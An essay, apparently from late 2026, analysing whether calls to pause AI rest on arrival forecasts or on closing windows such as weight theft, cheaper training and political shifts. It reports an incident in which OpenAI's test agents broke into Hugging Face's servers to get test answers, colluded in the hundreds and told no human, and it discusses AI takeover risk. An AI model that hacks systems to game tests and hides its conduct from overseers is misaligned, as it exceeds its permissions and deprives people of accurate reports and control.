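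Stealing a model's weights might take only hours, and nobody can undo the theft. The blogger Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. This shows that outsiders could get in, but not that they could copy the weights, or when a government will try. Repeated tests by hired attackers with a government's resources would be a better measure. If they needed a day to steal the weights this year and failed after three months next year, the time available to act would be growing.

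The damage from a theft also depends on what the model can do. A thief gains some months by taking today's best model, but might gain the whole intelligence explosion by taking an automated AI researcher. So Christiano's argument is much more urgent for someone who expects powerful AI soon. His pause could end once companies had good enough security and knew how to align the next models.

One objection is that the thief would still have far less computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. A Chinese company with stolen weights could therefore run far fewer copies of the model and test far fewer ideas. This is reassuring if the stolen model is roughly as good as a skilled researcher, but less so if it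 is already superintelligent, because a ninth of the computing power could then be enough for a catastrophe.

### Cheaper training and hidden computers

An international halt needs a way to catch cheats. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose doing this mainly by tracking chips, since frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models trained on that scale. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

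Better algorithms make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would therefore have to find clusters a third as large every year. If 16 chips were the right limit today, the equivalent limit after *t* years would be

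16 ÷ 3ᵗ

That is about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after two and a half. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and his colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress. Progress may also be faster now, since Cotra inferred that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. At that pace, the operations needed would fall 9-fold to 27-fold a year, and the limit would shrink from 16 chips to one in 10 to 15 months. Other developers couldn't use Anthropic's methods until they leaked, so poor security would make a limit on computing harder to enforce.

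For this reason the draft agreement restricts research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the same draft, points out that controlling computing alone would not limit progress in data and algorithms. Some research would also undermine the inspections, such as work on spreading one training run across separate sites (decentralised training). Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. Governments could therefore check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

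A ban on research would slow the loss, but it couldn't make researchers forget what they already know. Cheaper training is the best-supported case of a shrinking chance to act, because its rate is at least roughly known and training only gets cheaper. It doesn't support a deadline of exactly one year, though, because a threefold drop makes inspection harder and more intrusive but not impossible. In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues thought their plan would be "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it then. A year later, Lifland still lists it among the deals that the United States should try to negotiate.

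They give two other reasons not to wait. The first is that AI chips will spread, and some governments may build large secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet. The second is that once a company has trained a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Much more invasive inspection would be needed as soon as that model existed. AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor, which weakens any plan that depends on noticing dangerous behaviour in time.

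A pause could also become less stable over time. In Gan's model, two countries freeze their AI but keep building data centres, so their computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheat can advance and the less time the other country has to respond. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it did so two years later, it would need only 5.74 months. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

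These figures are not forecasts, because Gan made up or borrowed most of the inputs. But they show a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred deal, whose pause would last from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or a limit on how many chips each country adds. In the model, the growing stock of chips weakens the agreement, so the problem would arise even if nobody's AI improved.

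### Money

A company can also commit to so much spending that it can't afford to stop training new models. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for them. If its chief executive stopped training new models and customers left for a rival, the company might not survive, and its lenders and suppliers would suffer too. The company, its lenders and its suppliers therefore all have a reason to lobby against a halt.

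In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was calling for slower progress while preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He didn't think the industry should police itself. Lobbying may also weaken what governments do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. In early December he held closed-door briefings with two House committees, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. The briefings show that he has access to lawmakers, but not how much he influences them.

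These pressures mostly make it harder to withdraw AI that people already use. Stopping research is easier, because a company could go on selling its existing models. Parrack defines pacing this way, as companies limiting the computing power they use for research while still deploying AI. If only one company stopped, a rival might release something better, but a rule that applied to every company would remove that problem. So growing commitments probably rule out a voluntary pause by one company well before they rule out a pause required by law. The ratio of commitments to revenue would show whether the pressure was rising, but not when stopping would become impossible, since governments have sometimes shut down profitable industries and can compensate the losers.

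### A twelve-month deadline for staff

*AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a 2026 essay, sets a deadline without forecasting superintelligence. It argues that AI companies still behave with some care because they need skilled staff who worry about safety and could leave. According to the essay, two changes will weaken the threat of staff leaving. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably go public within 6 to 18 months and then answer to shareholders. AI will also take over more of junior safety researchers' work, making them easier to replace, and safety talent will be scarce for perhaps only another 12 to 18 months.

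The writer's main example is a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support, but the government still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. The writer thinks staff will rarely have a better opportunity, because the moral question was simple and the opponent was clear. The writer says nobody will organise a petition across companies about how to test models for deception, so safety staff should use their remaining influence to build safety into things that outlast them, such as the certification of business products and the rules on who pays when an autonomous system fails.

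This is really a claim about when it becomes too late to act, because its argument about shareholders would hold even if superintelligence were fifty years away. The argument about replacing staff needs only a modest forecast of what AI can do, but it fits badly with the essay's claim that companies can't fully automate safety research because people must keep checking the AI. If companies need those people, threatening to leave should still give them some leverage. The argument works better if executives care more about speed than about checking the AI, and so replace them anyway.

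Twelve months is a weak estimate, because it is the middle of the writer's range for the share sales and staff influence wouldn't vanish on the day of a sale. Going public might help outsiders by giving them more information, since people know about Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments from a securities filing.

Later in the year, staff seemed to have more influence than the essay suggests. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international cooperation on how fast AI improves itself (Tang 2026, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views on X by the time Smith (2026) wrote *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.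 Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Days later Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed.

Those concessions may have had other causes. But Coxon reached people by speaking in public, which doesn't depend on how hard he was to replace. Staff could lose their bargaining power inside companies while becoming more influential outside them. The essay's argument will be more convincing if the companies stop making concessions like these after they go public.

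### Political openings in the autumn of 2026

Governments joined the discussion during the same months. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to their test. Tang writes that hundreds of agents colluded and none tried to tell a human. Amodei later gave this incident and the faster pace of AI progress as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

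In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

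President Trump's tone changed too. On 14 September the Associated Press reported, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

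Visible incidents and stronger AI probably explain much of this movement, although the open letter, Coxon's resignation and the approaching midterm elections came at about the same time. None of these developments limits what a company may build. Still, someone trying to arrange a treaty was in a better position in December than in August, when the two governments had announced no talks on AI. The chance that political action succeeds may therefore grow for a while, offsetting some or all of the loss rate.

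In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (quoted by josefely, 2026, in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks people don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If they did, he argues, the American government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of rare machines. On this view, governments could still stop the race but don't yet want to.

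### Whether to pause now or later

If support is growing, an early pause might waste it. In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil thought it was too early to pause, and Patel used the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" as the episode's subtitle. A pause would have to last for years while companies lost money and patients waited for treatments that AI might have found. Voters who had never seen what advanced AI could do might decide the danger was imaginary, and governments would then find a second pause harder to arrange than the first.

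Kokotajlo doesn't think there is time for people to learn in this way. He told Patel that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. He also thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he is right about the timing, an event dramatic enough to persuade everyone might come too late. His colleague Lifland would pause development first and then negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing.

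Much of this disagreement comes from their forecasts, because waiting two years would do far less harm under Erdil's forecast than under Kokotajlo's. But they also need to estimate how much more evidence the public requires. The incident at Hugging Face led to promises and negotiations although nobody was hurt, so political change doesn't seem to require a catastrophe. But the changes so far fall well short of a pause, and the next incident may not be as harmless.

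Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI by mistake. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI more than intended. She also thinks a halt is very unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that later generations won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe.

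This directly answers wolajacy, who expected a pause to cause a slump from which AI might not recover. Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause of a few years, because the chips, published research and commercial demand would still exist. Her view is less certain for a halt lasting decades, especially one that also banned the research. She also disputes that involving the public is very dangerous, which is relevant to Erdil's worry. Campaigners who want the public to understand the stakes can explain them now, without waiting for a more powerful AI to do it.

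### Pacing without pausing

Amodei thinks the right time to slow down has only just come. People proposed a pause in 2023, but he thinks it would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the same reason for waiting that Ord called nearsightedness. Amodei believes it no longer applies, because today's models can cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

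He still opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also sees harm in delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies advance. The most novel part is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment. The AI Futures Project estimated how far the shorter and longer waits would each postpone its two milestones.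 For the longer wait, it assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to a top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the waiting period, at its starting length, would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much, the agency would have to lengthen the period a lot, or other limits would have to provide most of the delay. Postponing a training run would gain even less time. Lifland's group estimates that delaying one large run by six weeks while research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model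 slightly underestimates this effect.

Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50, when Häggström wants him to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer number than 50. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total.

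Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't expect that to be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic speeds up its rivals by trying to stay ahead of them. Amodei admits leading the field accelerates it, but says a leader has more power to get others to copy its safety practices.

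One option between a waiting period and a worldwide halt is a pause by a single company, which Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company would stop capabilities research, define the terms of the pause for itself, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't join in. Irving thinks such a pause isn't necessarily harder to get than the promise some people would prefer, in which a company agrees to pause if others do. To act on that promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really going to stop, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A single company could start a pause quickly, so this option could remain after it was too late to negotiate a treaty. But the pause would use up some of the company's lead, and a theft could remove the lead altogether.

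### China and the options worth preserving

How much the United States can slow down alone depends on China. Parrack thinks it can slow down because of its advantage in computing power. Gan is less confident. In his model, if the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's own work safer increase the risk to the world as a whole, because they slow the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. Limiting what the follower can learn or develop would allow more time in the model, which is another reason to improve security before slowing down.

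An agreement would avoid this problem, but China has to want one. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept limits that permanently keep it in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their debate that if America may need a global treaty, it should stop antagonising China. It is hard to follow both recommendations, because a threat might persuade China to negotiate, or it might convince China's leaders that they can't rely on any agreement and must catch up as fast as they can.

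RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, recommends preparing for several of these outcomes at once. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its proposed "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*. The United States would spend money now on tracking AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, on technology for verifying agreements, and on emergency plans for a crisis. It could later choose between very different policies, including a verified global moratorium, a joint project with China, or an attempt to dominate AI alone. The best choice depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how close the danger is and whether countries can restrain themselves. RAND favours strategies that gain time if the danger is close, but the case for going faster is stronger if it is far off. Clark thinks American policy currently focuses on speeding AI up and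 neglects the means to slow it down.

RAND's advice doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, so it is useful to people who disagree about that. But a government can't preserve every option by preparing to use it. While inspectors develop ways to verify a moratorium, companies will keep making training cheaper, and one of them might train a model that is already dangerous to run. Better security and a record of where the chips are would help with almost any later policy, including a decision not to pause. But a moratorium's chances of success depend partly on how much AI improves while governments are still deciding.

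## Evidence that tells the two claims apart

Faster AI would make theft more damaging and inspection harder, so people often make the arrival claim and the window claim together. When somebody says that people must act within a year, five questions help to find out which one they are relying on:

1. Would they still say it if they knew that superintelligence was ten years off?
2. Do they name an action, and do they explain what would end its usefulness?
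3. Does their forecast assume that nobody slows down?
4. Does their urgency rise and fall with forecasts of arrival, or with political events?
5. What do they tell people to stop doing?

The ten-year question removes only the forecast. If the urgency disappears too, it came from the arrival claim or the small-chance claim, since both need some chance of early arrival. If the urgency remains, it comes from something else, such as the years needed to negotiate a treaty.

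People are bad at guessing what they would say in a different situation, so it helps to find somebody close to that situation. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, thinks it is too early to pause. But according to Patel, he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilization needs a plan that makes sense. Apparently someone with a long forecast can reject an immediate pause and still want a plan. Erdil is an imperfect stand-in, though, because he also sees some chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In July, Wiblin (2026) came close to answering the question directly, with a claim about lead time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said that even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036, society would have very little time to work out how to absorb the shock without descending into violence or authoritarianism.

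Some deadlines for action only restate a forecast, and we can identify them by asking what would make the action useless. If only superintelligence would make a pause useless, then "the window closes in 2027" means "superintelligence arrives in 2027". The speaker has a separate reason to hurry if theft or a cheaper training method could make the pause useless sooner.

Jurkovic's older forecasts show why the no-slowdown condition matters. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024) gives the end of 2027 as his median for AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. When a reader asked about superintelligence, he gave mid-2029. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI quickly if nothing got in the way, and attributed the later date largely to treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. Mid-2029 is therefore probably at least a year later than his forecast without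 a slowdown. The gap also suggests that he thought people could still slow AI down.

A single statement can be enough to answer the question about what to stop doing, while the question about forecasts and politics requires several statements by the same person over time. A speaker can easily add an item to a list of good ideas, but telling people to drop their projects will annoy them, so a speaker who does it probably means it. Advice about slow projects is especially useful, because the arrival claim is a reason to abandon them and the lead-time claim is a reason to start them.

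### Four statements from November 2026

Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence applies only if nobody slows down, while his 10% chance of takeover allows for the possibility that somebody does. Dividing 10% by one-third, which gives 30%, therefore doesn't show how often he expects superintelligence to take over. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the takeover risk is 20% at full speed and zero after a serious slowdown, and that each course is equally likely. The overall risk is then 10%. But if only a superintelligence could take over, one built at full speed would do so 60% of the time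 (20% divided by one-third). Christiano's 10% therefore includes an estimate, which he didn't state, of how likely people are to slow down in time.

Theft is one of his reasons to slow down now rather than later. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when an intelligence explosion starts going wrong, and to respond. This is a window claim, because a company that waits until it sees trouble may not see it in time or may be unable to stop it. With ten years to spare, companies could probably fix both problems without stopping their research, so most of the urgency still comes from the forecast. Christiano described the change as one from a hypothetical future risk to a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months.

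Shlegeris also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. The opening of his statement, which Häggström quotes, contains a forecast and reasons for it, but no demand and no explicit condition about slowing down. His forecast matches Christiano's if he was assuming that companies go at full speed. If he was instead predicting what companies will really do, his estimate for the case where they don't slow down must be higher than one in three, since they might slow down.

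He also estimates that superintelligence is more likely than not within three years. Given a one-in-three chance in the first year, the total reaches 50% with only a 25% chance that it arrives in the next two years if it hasn't already. So under his estimates the coming year could be the most dangerous of the three, but considerable danger would remain in the other two.

Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence without a slowdown is perhaps early 2028, yet he thinks a pause or aggressive pacing may be necessary within 6 to 12 months. He is the most specific of the four about what people should stop doing. He wants most non-technical people in AI safety to switch to pressuring the companies or lobbying California. He would add lobbying Congress or the Trump administration only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face happens within six months.

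This advice suits a short forecast, since ordinary lobbying in Washington would be worth doing again if there were ten years to go. But Jurkovic's condition for federal lobbying is about politics. He evidently thinks Washington won't act in time without a shock, whatever the forecasts.

On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, he published an open letter to his family. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, reports that he gave humanity about even odds of being destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 unless AI development slows substantially. He gave a 5–20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. He wants a pause within a year, but if both figures assume no slowdown, most of the risk he estimates (30 to 45 of the 50 percentage points) falls after that deadline.

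Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, call a pause or substantial pacing "incredibly urgent" if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. They fear that companies will fail to align it and will then use it to build its successors. They also fear theft by China, but this too assumes that a company trains such an AI soon. Their wish for an international agreement depends less on the forecast, because anyone who thinks, as Lifland does, that safety needs many years of slowdown would want to start negotiating even with ten years left.

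| | Christiano | Shlegeris (opening) | Jurkovic | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still urgent with ten years to go? | Better security, yes; an immediate pause, probably not | Probably not | Probably not | A treaty, yes; an immediate pause, probably not |
| Action, and what ends its usefulness | Pausing algorithmic progress; theft, or an explosion that companies fail to notice in time | No action | Pause or aggressive pacing; an intelligence explosion before anyone solves alignment | Pause, then a treaty; a misaligned AI researcher, or theft |
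| Assumes no slowdown? | The one in three does; the 10% doesn't | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Follows forecasts or politics? | Mostly forecasts | Forecasts | Forecasts, except for federal lobbying | Forecasts for the timing; it wanted a slowdown earlier |
| What should people stop? | Improving algorithms before security is good enough | No advice | Most current non-technical projects | Frontier AI development |
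| Reading | Small chance, mixed with window | Small chance | Window derived from an arrival forecast | Arrival, mixed with lead time |

The answers about ten years are inferences from the reasons each person gave, because nobody put the question to them.

None of the four relies on the window claim alone. Christiano comes closest, since poor security would be a problem on any timeline, but he wants a pause now because he thinks superintelligence might come before the companies fix their security. Shlegeris's "small chance" is one in three, so it is small only in that he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. The AI Futures Project makes the arrival claim about an AI researcher, not full superintelligence.

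### What happened when the forecasts moved

Predicted arrival dates for superintelligence moved later after mid-2025, then sharply earlier in 2026. If people demand action because they expect superintelligence soon, their demands should have weakened and then strengthened.

In early 2025, forecasts put AGI only a few years away. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes much of this to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. In January, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three. In *AI 2027*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

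Expectations of fast progress then weakened. Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast on 20 August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that by then AI might be able to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Progress had been fast, but not fast enough to reach that level. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", Wiblin recalls, and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later Karpathy tried newer agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

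Jurkovic was still lengthening his forecast in February 2026, when he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* moving his median for AGI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. He had predicted slightly too much progress for 2025, and the progress that did occur affected the real world less than he expected.

By April the AI Futures Project was moving the other way. Until the autumn it mainly forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. These were the forecasters' medians:

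| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed April's change to new data on how long a task AI could handle. They now thought that length was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from reliably doing three-year tasks to reliably doing one-year tasks.

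The August medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters were still very unsure. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared actual progress with their own scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and by August it was 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest forecasts of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters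 thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland therefore thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive at least two years before his August median for the automated coder, which is less advanced.

The group's demands also changed, though not at the same times. In April 2025 it presented *AI 2027* as a prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation". By mid-August 2026 it had published its international Plan A and a proposal for pacing AI companies in the United States. Lifland's median for the automated coder was still 2030, and the group reported that its forecasts hadn't changed much since its previous update. So it wanted a slowdown well before METR's study, and after the study it wanted an industry-wide pause as soon as possible. The November forecasts seem to have affected when the group wanted to slow down more than whether it wanted to, although the shorter forecasts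 in April may have contributed to the earlier proposals.

Wiblin's forecast and his view on slowing AI down changed together. In 2023 he decided not to sign an open letter in favor of a pause, and he remained ambivalent for years. By July 2026 his forecast had shortened by about a year, and he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the drawbacks. He recorded the episode before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain his change of mind. But he noted that leading companies wanted the ability to coordinate a pause, which may have made the idea seem more practical.

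Jurkovic provides the best comparison because on 17 November 2026 he returned his median forecast for AGI to around the end of 2027, the date he had given in December 2024. In 2024, when that date was three years away, he advised people to get jobs where they would have influence and to prepare plans for a moment in 2025 or 2026 when he expected strong political support for locking down the AI companies. He also warned that persuading companies to pause would get harder as the race heated up, which is a window claim. In November 2026, with the date only a year away, he wanted a pause within months, as one would expect if the urgency came from the forecast.

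One part of his advice changed for some other reason. In 2024 he left the AI safety community off his list of important players because he thought outsiders without much money or standing would have little leverage. In 2026 he listed pressuring the companies among the best things non-technical people could do. The promises companies made in the autumn of 2026 may have persuaded him that outside pressure works.

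Other people's demands didn't weaken when forecasts lengthened. In November 2025, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2030, Häggström declared that crunch time had begun, and Scher and his colleagues published their draft treaty. Neither the declaration nor the treaty depended on superintelligence being a year away. Greenblatt's August 2025 post doesn't help tell the two claims apart, because he only made a forecast and didn't call for any action.

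This is a weak experiment. The lengthening was too small to test the ten-year question, since Jurkovic moved his median by two years and Greenblatt moved his 2033 estimate by five percentage points. In 2026, forecasts shortened during the same months as the Hugging Face incident, the staff's open letter and the first talks between America and China, so it is hard to tell which made people feel more urgency. The people involved also read one another's work, and many changed their minds because of the same METR study.

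### What to look for in 2027

The arrival claim and the window claim can both be true, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the other. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports each claim. It is how much more probable the observation is if that claim is true than if it is false.

For example, Cotra's extrapolation has the pace of AI progress doubling again by about May 2027, to roughly four times its old rate. Suppose METR measures the pace again then. Someone who is one-third confident that AI's speed-up compounds might give a fourfold pace a 50% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A fourfold result would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, and their confidence should rise to about 71%. If the pace was still around double the old rate, the ratio would be 50% ÷ 90%, or 0.56, and their confidence should fall to about 22%. These percentages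 are only illustrative, and METR's uncertainty is wide enough that a result between two and three times the old rate would be hard to interpret.

Similar acceleration at a second company, such as Google DeepMind, would also support the arrival claim, because it would be harder to attribute to the way Anthropic measures itself. An AI that could invent good research methods it had never seen would support the claim too. Epoch AI's tests found that models couldn't yet do this.

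Wiblin suggests watching for progress in messier work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, has put AI managers in charge of a café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July Wiblin described their progress as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". If the AI managers started making a profit and competing with human managers, he would take that as strong evidence that full AGI was close. That success would bear on the weakest part of the case for arrival within a year, the step from AI research to everything else.

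Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a superhuman AI researcher exists, because a company can keep private whether it would rather lose its AI or its human researchers. More surveys like OpenAI's would help.

If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, it will matter how much companies slowed down. A token slowdown wouldn't explain a forecast that was wrong by a year. Lifland estimates that even a 60–90 day waiting period would delay progress by only about two months. That could explain why a forecast of November 2027 failed, but not one of March. Mowshowitz allows more time than the AI Futures Project does. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody deliberately slowed down and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

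The window claim needs different evidence. The theft of a leading model's weights would strongly support it, but would be little evidence of when the leader will reach superintelligence. If a government ordered a halt and then couldn't find the computers being used to violate it, that would also support the claim. The failure of a bill in a legislature is much weaker evidence, because another bill can pass the next year.

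The window claim would be less plausible if hired attackers spent months trying to steal a model and failed, if a company stopped its research for half a year and kept its customers, or if a severe incident opened the federal route that Jurkovic considers closed for now. The clearest evidence against his deadline would be a pause that began in 2028 and still gave researchers enough time to solve alignment.

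Some events will get a lot of attention in 2027 but should hardly change anyone's view of either claim:

- AI that can beat any video game or fold laundry, since even Erdil expects both.
- A record score on a benchmark that leading models have nearly completed.
- Another well-known person with a shorter forecast, if they got it from the same METR study.
- An open letter with more signatures than the last one, unless the people who sign it have new information or can carry out what it asks for.
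- A year without superintelligence in which the leading companies really did stop. The pause would show that stopping was still possible in 2027, but it wouldn't show whether 2027 was the last chance, or what the companies would have built.

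## What follows when a date passes without catastrophe

If 2027 ends with no superintelligence, takeover or deliberate slowdown, people who warned of disaster that year will look foolish, and critics will say that nobody should listen to such warnings again. Whether the critics are right depends on what those people predicted and how likely they said it was.

### How much a quiet year should change

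Imagine two equally credible forecasters. One gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, as Shlegeris did, and the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the year has gone in a way that the one-in-three forecaster thought 67% likely and the 5% forecaster thought 95% likely. A listener should multiply their trust in each forecaster by that percentage, then rescale so that the two add up to 100%:

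trust in the one-in-three forecaster = (0.5 × 0.667) ÷ (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 41%

A reader might start out trusting two forecasters equally, one who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving by a certain date and one who gives it 5%. If the date passes without superintelligence, trust in the 5% forecaster rises only to 59%, so one miss is weak evidence. If superintelligence had arrived, trust in the one-in-three forecaster would have risen to 87%, because the other forecaster had thought it so unlikely.

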